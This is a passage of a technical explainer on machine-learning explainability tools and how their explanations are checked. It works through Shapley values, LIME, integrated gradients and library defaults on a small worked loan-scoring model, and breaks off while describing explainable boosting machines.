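# Explainability tools for AI developers, and how their explanations are checked

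## What an explanation of a model's output is, and what can be checked about it

Explainability tools are methods, usually packaged as software, for working out why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rules from training on data, and developers use such models to screen loan applications, read medical scans and write text. An explanation is what the tool produces: a number for each input, a picture with some regions highlighted, a sentence, or a change to the input that would have reversed the result. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses a similarly wide definition and adds that the definition sets no standard of quality. Much of the subject is about checking explanations because one can be wrong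 or unintelligible and still count as an explanation.

### Why the code and the weights are not enough

Why would developers need an explainability tool when they wrote the model's code and can print all its weights, the numbers that training adjusts?

In ordinary software, behaviour traces back to code that a person wrote. A delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that feature, and if the tip comes out wrong, a developer can find the line responsible. A neural network's code has no such line. It describes how to multiply the inputs by the weights, add up the results and pass them to the next layer, and much the same code would work for a network that grades essays or one that flags fraud. Those networks differ in their weights, which nobody chose. Training typically starts from random weights and adjusts them slightly, over a very large number of examples, in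 whichever direction reduces the error, so the only documented reason for any particular weight is that the adjustments made the error slightly smaller.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei quotes Chris Olah, a fellow founder of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that neural networks are "grown more than they are built". Developers can inspect every weight in a network, but there are far too many to make sense of, and a single weight means very little alone. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes prediction opacity, our failure to understand the function that a network has learned, from learning opacity, our failure to understand how training arrived at that function. Explainability tools mostly address prediction opacity. Publishing the code helps outsiders even less, because most users could not get an intelligible explanation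 from it, as Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

It helps to have one model where anyone can look up the right answer. The loan model takes four yes-or-no facts about an applicant, each 1 if present and 0 if not:

- a: a short credit history
- b: high credit utilization, meaning the applicant already uses most of the credit available
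- c: a past delinquency, meaning a seriously late payment
- d: many recent inquiries, the checks that lenders make when someone applies for credit

It computes a score from these, s = −6 + 4ab + 3c + 2.5d, and the lender refuses the loan when s exceeds 0. The term 4ab adds 4 only when a short history and high utilization occur together.

The score, s, is the log-odds of default (failure to repay), which is the natural logarithm of the odds. If p is the probability of default, the odds are p/(1 − p). A score of 0 means even odds, or p = 50%, and any score converts back to a probability by p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). Modellers like this scale because effects add up on it. A past delinquency adds 3 to anybody's score, which multiplies the odds of default by e³, about 20. The resulting change in percentage points can be small or very large, as the full table of the model's behaviour shows.

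| Short history and high utilization together? | Past delinquency? | Many inquiries? | Score s | Probability of default | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | −6 | 0.2% | Accept |
| No | No | Yes | −3.5 | 2.9% | Accept |
| No | Yes | No | −3 | 4.7% | Accept |
| No | Yes | Yes | −0.5 | 37.8% | Accept |
| Yes | No | No | −2 | 11.9% | Accept |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.5 | 62.2% | Refuse |
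| Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 73.1% | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3.5 | 97.1% | Refuse |

Delinquency raises the predicted risk from 0.2% to 4.7% for an applicant with no other risk factor, and from 62.2% to 97.1% for an applicant with the other three.

The applicant whose refusal needs explaining has all four factors, so s = 3.5. An explanation also needs a reference input to compare the applicant with, which here is someone with none of the four factors, at s = −6. Many tools work by dividing up the gap between the two scores, which is 9.5 in this case. The example is invented. Its effect sizes of 4, 3 and 2.5 come from a hypothetical case in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), by Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, and the starting value of −6 was added to complete the formula.

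### Kinds of explanation

A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour. For the loan model, the explanation is that it refuses every applicant who has a short history, high utilization, and a delinquency or many inquiries (or both), and refuses nobody else. A local explanation accounts for a single output, such as this applicant's 3.5. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each feature (each input to the model) a number for its contribution. Here delinquency would get 3 and inquiries 2.5. The remaining 4 comes from history and utilization jointly, so somebody has to choose how to split it between them.

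The loan model is also an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read its formula, so it needs no second method to explain it. A post-hoc explanation is instead computed for a finished model that was not built to be readable. In *Position*, a paper calling for firmer foundations in the field, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but note that there is no known way to build an interpretable large language model. Post-hoc tools are often the only option. Running them on a model as simple as the loan model would be pointless in practice, but it is useful for learning because the reader can compare the tool's output with the formula.

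A model that is called interpretable may not be interpretable. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of attention, a mechanism in language networks that assigns weights to the words in a text. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the network's output until tests by other researchers cast doubt on that explanation.

Post-hoc tools have dominated the field's history. In 2016, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour around a single input. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, which builds on Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all the orders in which features can switch from their reference values to their actual ones. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began a programme on explainable AI in 2016. *Beyond Explainable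 AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) credits the programme with bringing post-hoc methods into the mainstream while interpretable models became something of an afterthought. Researchers working on language models instead studied activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. According to Amodei, Anthropic started this work in 2021 and later identified more than 30 million human-readable concepts inside one of its models. Interest in fully reverse-engineering networks has since declined. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it was turning to more practical problems, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic toward safety work likely to matter within 18 months.

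### What developers want explanations for

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organizations and found that the main users of explanations were the engineers who built the models, rather than the people affected by the decisions. All the deployed tools they heard about were local. More recently, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. When asked for their goals, 58.8% named understanding patterns in data, 58.8% named trust, 52.9% named debugging, and only 8.8% named compliance with regulations. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more likely to respond. Still, the results suggest that "explain the model" can mean several different tasks.

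If a typing error changes an applicant's credit utilization from 9% to 90% and the model rejects the loan application, the developer wants a local explanation that points to utilization, so that they know to check that entry. The explanation can be as technical as necessary, because the developer can correct the entry and run the model again.

Reliance on an irrelevant signal is harder to establish. A model that reads chest scans might rely on the hospital's stamp in the corner of the image. One explanation that highlights the stamp is grounds for suspicion, but the developer needs to know how often this happens across thousands of scans, which takes a global explanation or many local ones. Shanklin and colleagues observe that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of the mistake and lead the developer to fix the wrong thing.

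Some explanations are meant to justify a decision to somebody else, such as a refused applicant, a clinician or a bank's internal risk team. These readers usually cannot rerun the model. An applicant can do little with a list of log-odds. Two or three reasons in plain words, which US law already requires lenders to give, would be more useful, as would a counterfactual explanation describing a small change to the application that would have got it accepted. A risk team might want to see how the score responds to many small changes in the input, because a sudden jump can be a sign of an unstable model. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of people who build news recommenders, cites earlier work in which even engineers debugging models needed different explanations depending on their background and task.

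### What an auditor can check

The provider is the organization that runs the model and issues explanations of its outputs. An auditor is anyone, inside or outside the provider, who checks those explanations. The auditor can check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether the provider computed it as declared, and whether its reader can use it. Passing one of these checks does not guarantee passing the others.

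Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation correctly describes what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. Suppose an explanation of the loan model says that high credit utilization counts against every applicant. Any loan officer would find this plausible, but it is false, because an applicant with a long credit history gets the same score whether utilization is high or low (the term 4ab is 0 either way). Experience in lending doesn't help the officer spot the error and may well make it harder to spot. Changing b from 0 to 1 for such an applicant reveals the error, because the score stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg say that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to assess the explanation would not need it. Their worst case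 is a judge who relies on a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

A plausible explanation is easier to mistake for a faithful one when it is written in fluent prose, as explanations of language models can be. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) discusses a tool that describes a model's internal state in words, for instance that the model is deciding to soften bad news. This description is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful to what is happening inside the model.

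Checking whether an explanation is faithful requires a definite claim, and everyday wording is often too vague to provide one. "The short credit history was a reason for the refusal" could mean that the lender would have accepted the applicant without it. That is true for the applicant with all four factors, whose score would fall from 3.5 to −0.5. It could also mean that a short history is enough by itself to cause a refusal, which is false, since the score would then be −6. Shanklin and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement among tests of faithfulness arises because each test resolves this kind of ambiguity differently.

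Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision it explains. If the refused applicant would have repaid, a faithful explanation describes how the model made that mistake, which is what someone debugging it wants.

It is often easier to check whether the provider computed the explanation as declared. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that every feature attribution depends on assumptions, including the choice of reference, what it means for a feature to be absent, and which nearby inputs to try, and that all of these should be reported alongside the numbers. Suppose the provider of the loan model declares a reference with no risk factors but runs the tool with one that already has a past delinquency. The reference score is then −3, not −6, and the gap to divide shrinks from 9.5 to 6.5. Delinquency gets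 a contribution of 0, because the applicant and the reference no longer differ on it. The model has not changed, and the numbers may be accurate for the reference that was used, but that reference was not the one declared. An auditor with access to the model can catch this by rerunning the tool with the declared settings, without judging whether those settings were wise.

Phillips and colleagues call an explanation meaningful if its intended recipient understands it, so the same text can be meaningful to a developer but not to a customer. An explanation can also be understood without being useful. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe a highlighted mammogram that correctly marks a lesion the radiologist had already found but doesn't help with diagnosing it or deciding what to do next.

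Measuring whether people do better work with explanations than without them does not, on its own, show that the explanations are accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in a text, supposedly the ones that drove the model's output. When the output is correct, the system highlights random meaningful words, and when it is wrong, random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to trust outputs with highlighted words and distrust those with highlighted punctuation. Their decisions improve, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model reached any of its outputs.

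## Scoring the inputs that drove a prediction

Most of the 9.5-point gap between the refused applicant and the reference is easy to divide among the four factors. But 4 points are hard to divide, because a short history and high utilization add them only when they occur together. Many of the differences between attribution methods result from how they treat such interactions, and a real model can contain thousands of them.

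### Shapley values

Shapley values are computed from a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are "present". For the loan model, let a present feature take the applicant's value, 1, and an absent feature take the reference's value, 0. Then v is −6 for the empty set, still −6 for {a}, −2 for {a, b} and 3.5 for all four features.

To calculate the Shapley values, we switch the factors on one at a time and record how far the score moves at each step. In the order a, b, c, d, the moves are 0, 4, 3 and 2.5. If b comes before a, then a gets the 4 instead, because the score moves by 4 only when both are on. There are 24 possible orders, and a comes after b in 12 of them, so a's average is (12 × 4 + 12 × 0)/24 = 2, and so is b's. Delinquency (c) moves the score by 3 and inquiries (d) by 2.5 wherever they fall in the order. The Shapley values are therefore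 a = 2, b = 2, c = 3 and d = 2.5, which add up to 9.5.

The usual formula groups the orders by which features have already arrived:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of feature i, n is the number of features, |S| is the number of features in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For a, only the sets containing b contribute: {b}, {b, c} and {b, d}, with a weight of 1/12 each, and {b, c, d}, with a weight of 1/4. The weights total 1/2, so the Shapley value of a is 1/2 × 4 = 2.

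Without the short history, the score would be 4 lower, at −0.5, and the lender would accept the application. The value of a is only 2 because it is an average over orders, and in half of those orders high utilization has not yet been added when the short history is, although this applicant has both. The value c = 3 means that the model adds 3 for a delinquency. Finding out whether delinquency causes default requires different evidence.

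The 4 is split evenly because the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised the method in 1953 to divide a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game, derived it from requirements that a fair division should meet. Sarpong and Commey list four: the shares must add up to the total, interchangeable players must get equal shares, a player who never changes the payoff must get nothing, and the shares in a sum of games must be the sums of the shares in each game. The last requirement lets us take the loan model's terms separately. All of 3c goes to c and all of 2.5d to d, because no other factor affects those terms. In 4ab the two factors are interchangeable, so each gets 2. Someone who rejects the equal-shares requirement, perhaps because applicants can pay down their balances but cannot lengthen their history, has no reason to accept this even split.

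Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, extended this argument to the wide class of explanation methods that give each feature a score and add the scores to a constant. They required the total to match the model's output and a feature absent from the input to get 0. They also required consistency, meaning that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect grows or stays the same whatever other features are present. Only Shapley values meet all three requirements. This is a strong result, but the proof takes the value function as given, so it doesn't establish what "absent" should mean. The paper also reports user studies in which SHAP values agreed better with human intuition than other methods, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

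Developers can avoid the forced split by asking for interactions. For models made of decision trees, SHAP's tree explainer can return a table with a row and a column for each feature. The diagonal cells hold each feature's own effect, and every other cell holds half the joint effect of its two features. The table below is for the loan model, with the same reference.

| | History (a) | Utilization (b) | Delinquency (c) | Inquiries (d) |
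|---|---|---|---|---|
| History (a) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Utilization (b) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delinquency (c) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Inquiries (d) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Each row adds up to that feature's Shapley value. The zeros on the diagonal for a and b show that neither factor has any effect alone, which can't be seen from the four single numbers. shapiq, a library built around interactions, can also compute them for tree models, but it returns single-feature scores by default, so the developer has to request interactions.

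### Getting Shapley values without running every combination

An exact calculation requires computing v for every set of features, and n features form 2ⁿ sets. Four features form 16 sets, 20 form about a million, and 30 form about a billion. Sarpong and Commey consider exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond 20 features.

One shortcut is to sample some of the orders at random. For the loan model, any single order gives feature a either 0 or 4. The average over 100 random orders will typically be within about 0.2 of the correct score, and halving that error takes four times as many orders. An error of 0.2 is too large to rank features whose scores are close.

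KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, replaces the averaging with a regression. It runs the model on many sets of features and fits a formula of the form

g = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises squared error, and a set with k features present counts with weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) × k × (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, sets of one or three get a weight of 1/4 each and sets of two get 1/8. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which in practice means forcing g to equal −6 and 3.5 there. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting over all the sets gives exactly the Shapley values.

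For the loan model, the fitted formula is −6 + 2a + 2b + 3c + 2.5d. For somebody whose only risk factor is a short history, the formula gives −4, but the model gives −6. The explanation matches the model at the applicant and at the reference, but it can be wrong for the people in between.

The regression takes less computation because it is fitted on only a sample of the possible sets of features. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the regression with sampling orders of features on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100, and found that the regression gave much more accurate estimates. SHAP's documentation gives a default of 2n + 2,048 samples, so for a model with 30 features it uses 2,108 samples, while there are roughly a billion possible sets. For each sample, the tool replaces the absent features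 with values from each row of a background dataset and averages the results, so with 100 background rows, explaining the prediction for one applicant can take about 210,000 runs of the model.

TreeSHAP is much faster but works only on decision trees and ensembles of them, such as those XGBoost trains. A tree sends each input through a series of splits to a leaf, which holds the output. TreeSHAP goes down every branch once and tallies how the feature sets of each size would divide at each split, so it doesn't have to list the sets. The running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of leaves per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with 32 leaves each and a depth of 5, that comes to 400,000 elementary steps, whether the data have 30 features or 300. The result is exact for whichever value function the developer picked, so it has no sampling error.

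### LIME

LIME asks how the model behaves near one input and answers with a simple formula that fits well there. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, write it out as an algorithm:

1. Generate many altered copies of the input.
2. Run the model on each copy.
3. Weight each copy by exp(−distance²/σ²), so that copies close to the original count for more. The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
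4. Fit a linear formula to the weighted results, with a penalty that pushes small coefficients towards 0.
5. Report the largest coefficients.

The loan model has only 16 possible inputs, so the fit can use all of them instead of a sample, with equal weights and no penalty. Each coefficient is then the average score with the factor on, minus the average with it off. Turning a on adds 4 to the score when b is on, which is half the cases, and nothing otherwise, so a's coefficient is 2. The four coefficients are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same as the Shapley values.

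The match depends on the loan model having no interactions among more than two factors. If three factors had to occur together to add the 4 points, each would get a Shapley value of 1.33, but the equal-weight fit would give each of them 1. Even for the loan model, the fitted constant is −7 rather than −6, so the formula predicts 2.5 for the applicant, whose actual score is 3.5. This gap can occur because LIME does not require its formula to match the output it is explaining.

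We can shrink the neighbourhood by cutting a copy's weight to a quarter for each factor switched off. The applicant then has weight 1, copies with one factor off have 1/4, copies with two off have 1/16, and so on. Copies with b on now hold 80% of the total weight, since 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8. Turning a on adds 4 only in those copies, so its coefficient becomes 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. The four coefficients are now 3.2, 3.2, 3 and 2.5, and delinquency drops from first to third.

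In general, if each switched-off factor multiplies the weight by r, then a and b get 4/(1 + r) each, and they overtake delinquency when r is below 1/3. I see no error in either ranking of the loan model's factors. The wide neighbourhood covers all kinds of applicants, while the narrow one covers people very like this applicant, nearly all of whom have the other half of the pair. A customer who receives only one of the rankings can't tell which neighbourhood was used. The documentation of ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME, warns that changing the neighbourhood's size can produce the opposite explanation.

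LIME's documentation sets the default width to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is 1.5 for the loan model. In LIME's source code, the weight is the square root of the expression in step 3, so each switched-off factor multiplies the weight by about 0.80. If half the training applicants have each factor, and we fit the score and ignore the penalty, a and b each get about 2.2. Setting the width to 0.6 gives the quarter weights and the other ranking. Using the published formula without the square root, at the default width, would give 2.4.

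LIME's coefficients also depend on the training data, because LIME draws its altered values according to how often each value occurs there. If only one training applicant in five has each factor, copies with b on become rare, and a's coefficient drops to about 0.95 at the default width, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes KernelSHAP as one case of a general method, in which a developer chooses a type of simple model, a way of altering the input and a measure of error, then finds the best fit. LIME fits the same description, but the two weight the altered inputs differently. LIME favours inputs near the applicant, whereas KernelSHAP gives the most weight to sets that contain nearly all or almost none of the features. Although people call KernelSHAP a local method, its explanation may therefore not describe how the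 model behaves in a small neighbourhood around the applicant.

Small neighbourhoods can also cause problems when LIME explains a decision rather than a score. If an application is so bad that the model refuses every nearby copy too, the fitted formula has no difference in outcomes to explain. Yadav and colleagues describe a variant, BorderLIME, that searches for the closest input with the opposite decision and runs LIME there, so the explanation describes a borderline applicant instead of the one who asked.

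### Gradients and integrated gradients

Neural networks allow another approach, because the software that trains them can compute gradients efficiently. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. We can apply this to the loan model by treating the four yes-or-no factors as numbers that can take any value between 0 and 1. The gradient with respect to a is then 4b, and with respect to b it is 4a. For the applicant, where every factor is 1, the four gradients are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5.

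These add up to 13.5, not 9.5, because the gradient measures the effect of a tiny change from the applicant's current values, which counts the pair's effect in full for both a and b. LIME's coefficients approach the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks towards the applicant. Gradients can also understate the factors' effects. Together, the factors raised the applicant's predicted probability of default from 0.2% to 97.1%, but the probability curve is nearly flat at 97.1%, so all four gradients on the probability scale are below 0.12.

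Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, deals with both problems by collecting gradients all the way from the reference to the input:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here x is the input, x′ is the reference, f is the model, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the straight line from x′ to x. On that line all four of the loan model's factors equal α, so the gradient for a is 4α, which rises from 0 to 4 and averages 2. The attributions are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which again add up to 9.5.

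Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps. With four steps and the gradient read at the start of each (α = 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), a and b get 1.5 each and the total is 8.5, which is 1 too low. Captum, a library for networks built in PyTorch, can return this shortfall as a "convergence delta", and Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* advises using more steps when it is large. A small delta means the approximation is accurate, but it isn't evidence that the reference was sensible.

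Integrated gradients also depends on how the model behaves on inputs that cannot occur. Suppose the loan model used 4a²b in place of 4ab. Every real applicant would get the same score, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, and the Shapley values would stay at 2 and 2. Integrated gradients would assign 2.67 to a and 1.33 to b, because the two formulas differ at values between 0 and 1, such as a = 0.5, which no applicant can have. This matters less for pixels, which vary continuously, though a half-dark photograph may still be unlike anything in the training data.

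Grad-CAM is a gradient method for networks that classify images. It works on one of the network's later layers, whose maps each record where in the image some learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the chosen class's score over each map to get a weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps, keeps only the positive values and stretches the result over the image as a heat map. *xai_evals* (Seth, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an X-ray with the areas that contributed most to a diagnosis highlighted. The heat map is coarse because the layer's maps have far fewer cells than the image has pixels. It can show that a network relied on the corner with the hospital's stamp, but a bright patch over a lung doesn't show what the network detected there.

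### What the developer has to choose

Anyone who runs one of these tools chooses a reference, even if only by accepting the software's default. Suppose the reference applicant has a short credit history and no other risk factor. The reference score is still −6, so the gap is still 9.5, but a now gets 0 and b gets the whole 4, which moves high utilization from joint last to first. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with a model that only multiplies two inputs, and they regard both answers as valid because the comparisons differ.

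Developers can judge a reference by whether it matches the question somebody is asking. To explain why an applicant was refused when a typical accepted customer was not, they would use accepted customers as the reference. The loan model's applicant with no risk factors is a sensible reference for a lender, but an all-black image is an odd one for a network that looks for dark spots on skin. Developers can also use many references and average the results. If half the references have no risk factors and half have only a short history, a gets an average score of 1 and b gets 3.

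A scoring method must also define "absent", because most models cannot run with an input missing. According to Lundberg and Lee, LIME sets a word's count to 0 in a text and replaces a patch of an image with the average of the neighbouring pixels. For a table of applicants, several definitions are possible, and the duplicated column discussed below shows how much the scores can depend on which one is used.

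Developers often overlook the choice of which output to explain. The Shapley values so far divide up the score, but we could equally divide up the probability of default, which is 96.8 percentage points higher for the applicant than for the reference. History and utilization then get 26.4 points each, delinquency 24.4 and inquiries 19.6. Delinquency is the biggest factor in the score but only the third biggest in the probability, even though the model, method and reference are the same.

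| Method and setting | a | b | c | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| Shapley values, reference has a short history | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| LIME, equal weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| LIME, each factor off cuts the weight to a quarter | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| Gradient at the applicant | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | 13.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
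| Shapley values of the probability, in points | 26.4 | 26.4 | 24.4 | 19.6 | 96.8 |
| LIME on the probability, equal weights, in points | 24.8 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 22.7 | 99.1 |

The two methods in the last two rows differ on which factor matters most, although they gave identical results for the score. Researchers have also found such differences on real models, which is a practical problem for anyone who has to act on the results.

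The number of samples is the easiest choice to get right, because more is better and the only drawback is a longer run. Captum's introductory example uses a tiny network with three inputs. Integrated gradients gives the first input of the first example a score of −0.59. GradientShap, which averages gradients over random points and noisy copies of the input, gives it −0.15 with only four samples. DeepLiftShap uses the same references as GradientShap without the random sampling, and it also gives −0.59. A developer who ran GradientShap once with those settings would badly underrate that input. Running a randomised tool several times with different seeds takes little extra time and shows how much the scores vary.

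### A duplicated column

Suppose the lender's data have a fifth column, e, with a second credit bureau's record of past delinquencies. This column always agrees with c, and the loan model ignores it. Suppose also that one applicant in five has a delinquency, independently of the other factors, and that we now compare the applicant with the whole population. Delinquency adds 3 points to the applicant's score and 0.6 to the average score, which leaves a difference of 2.4 points to assign.

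The marginal value function (libraries often call it "interventional") fills in absent features with values drawn from the data, regardless of the present features' values. Switching e on changes nothing because the model never uses e, so c gets 2.4 and e gets 0.

The conditional value function uses the average output among people who share the applicant's present features. If we know that e is 1, c must be 1 too, and the expected score rises by the full 2.4. Once either column is known, the other adds nothing. Each column comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 1.2.

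The marginal calculation is better for finding out which inputs the model uses. A developer who saw the conditional credit of 1.2 for e might spend a day looking for a dependence that does not exist. But the marginal calculation runs the model on people whose two records disagree, and there are no such people. A model can behave strangely on inputs like that without anyone noticing in normal use. The marginal credit also depends on differences between models that never affect a real applicant. If training had put the weight of 3 on e instead of c, every decision would be the same, but the marginal credit would move entirely to e, while the conditional credit would stay at 1.2 each.

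Conditional Shapley values are more useful than marginal ones for finding out what information a model's decisions reflect. A lender might drop a sensitive characteristic from its model but keep a column that almost perfectly predicts it. Marginal values would give the characteristic no credit, while conditional values would give it some, provided someone knew to include it in the calculation.

Sarpong and Commey note that the two value functions agree only when the features are independent, which is rare in lending data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional version. Because it is hard to estimate, they proposed approximating it by assuming independence, which amounts to the marginal version. "SHAP value" can therefore refer to either version.

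### What the current libraries compute by default

Most developers will encounter these choices as software defaults. With SHAP's tree explainer set to "auto", the meaning of the scores depends on whether the developer supplies optional background data. If the developer does, the explainer computes marginal Shapley values; SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows. Otherwise, it uses a "path-dependent" calculation, which follows the trees and weights each branch by the number of training examples that went down it.

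The path-dependent version only approximates a conditional calculation, although it is sometimes described as conditional. In the duplicated-column example, a tree that splits on c and never on e would still give e a score of zero, because the calculation uses only the tree's splits.

Units also vary with the model. SHAP's tree explainer returns log-odds by default for a two-class XGBoost or LightGBM classifier, the same unit as the loan model's score, but probabilities for a scikit-learn random forest. Swapping one model for the other could therefore change the ranking of the reasons even if both made the same predictions. SHAP checks by default that the values add up to the model's output, which catches calculation errors but cannot detect a bad reference. An optional fast mode considers only one order of the features. On the loan model, it would favour whichever of history and utilization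 came lower in the tree.

SHAP's kernel explainer runs on any function that turns inputs into outputs. Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, it has selected ten features by default. For a model with 30 features, a score of 0 may mean only that the feature was not selected. Code that relied on the earlier default can give different results after the upgrade.

LIME's tabular explainer draws 5,000 samples, fits a penalised linear regression and reports up to ten features. For a classifier, it fits the predicted probability, and it doesn't work with classifiers that don't provide one. It also sorts continuous features into quartiles, so a coefficient for credit utilization reflects whether the applicant is in, say, the top quarter of the training data. Anyone else in that quarter with the same other features would get the same coefficient, apart from sampling noise.

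Captum has no default method, so the developer picks one from a list that includes integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT is a faster method that passes differences from a reference back through the network. Captum's documentation suggests that a reference of all zeros can work for many tasks. InterpretML and Alibi are broader collections of explanation methods, and Shapley values are only a small part of each. InterpretML's kernel class calls the SHAP package, so its results depend on the installed version of SHAP. Alibi, from the company Seldon, has both KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* page gives the same default number of samples as SHAP and encourages users to experiment with that number.

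| Tool | Models it explains | Default result | Main cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP tree explainer | XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, PySpark and most scikit-learn trees | Exact Shapley values, marginal or path-dependent | Size of the trees, times the background rows if there are any |
| SHAP kernel explainer | Any function | Estimated marginal Shapley values, ten features selected | 2n + 2,048 samples, times the background rows |
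| LIME tabular explainer | Regressors, and classifiers with probabilities | Local linear coefficients, up to ten features | 5,000 model runs |
| Captum | PyTorch networks | Depends on the method chosen | For integrated gradients, one gradient calculation per step |
| InterpretML kernel class | Any prediction function | As SHAP kernel explainer | As SHAP kernel explainer |
| Alibi KernelSHAP | Any prediction function | Estimated Shapley values | 2n + 2,048 feature sets, times the background rows |

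SHAP is under active development. Its *Release notes* list version 0.51 in March 2026 and version 0.52 in May, with dozens of contributors, and SHAP has since published a release candidate for 0.53. Some updates have corrected how SHAP handles missing data. In March 2025, version 0.47.1 fixed incorrect SHAP values for tree models with missing data under newer versions of scikit-learn. Version 0.52 changed the graphics-card version of TreeSHAP so that missing values follow the same branch as in the original XGBoost model. Before these changes, an applicant who left a field blank could have received a wrong explanation even if the developer used SHAP correctly.

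LIME has had no new release for more than six years. piwheels' *lime* page, which tracks Python packages, lists version 0.2.0.1 of June 2020 as the latest. Ecosyste.ms' *Lime* page recorded the last code change in July 2024 and 124 open issues. The method is simple enough that old code can keep working, but a team that depends on it will probably have to fix incompatibilities itself. Captum has reached version 0.9.0, and Anaconda's *captum* page shows a package update in April 2026. However, Captum's developers have retired its visual interface, Captum Insights.

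For a tree-based model, I would start with SHAP's tree explainer, choose the background data deliberately, and record the output scale with the results. KernelSHAP is the fallback for models the developer can only query, and integrated gradients suits neural networks with continuous inputs. I would use LIME mainly for questions about how the model behaves near a particular input, and I would run it at several kernel widths.

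## Readable models, counterfactuals and summaries of the whole model

Delinquency has the largest score in the refused applicant's explanation, at 3 points, but the lender would have refused the loan even without the delinquency. The applicant can't learn this from the list of scores, and the lender can't use the list to learn how the model treats other people. A counterfactual search finds changes that would have led to approval, and a summary of the whole model helps the lender see how it treats other applicants. A more thorough solution is to train a model that people can read.

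### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is an interpretable model in the InterpretML library. It adds up separate contributions:

score = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is a curve that depends on one feature, and each fᵢⱼ depends on two. For a yes-or-no outcome such as default, the sum is the log-odds, as is the loan model's score.

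Training improves the curves one feature at a time. The algorithm fits a very small decision tree to the current model's errors using a single feature, say credit utilization, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It then does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all of them many times. *InterpretML* (2019), the paper on the library, says the steps are so small that the order of the features does not matter. *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023) explains that each tree splits its feature's range at a few points, so the trees add up to a stepped curve. An algorithm called FAST then picks the pairs of features that would most reduce the remaining error, and training adds terms for those pairs.

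Developers read the result as a graph for each curve and a heat map for each pair. To explain one prediction, they look up the applicant's value in each graph and heat map, then add the numbers to get the model's actual output.

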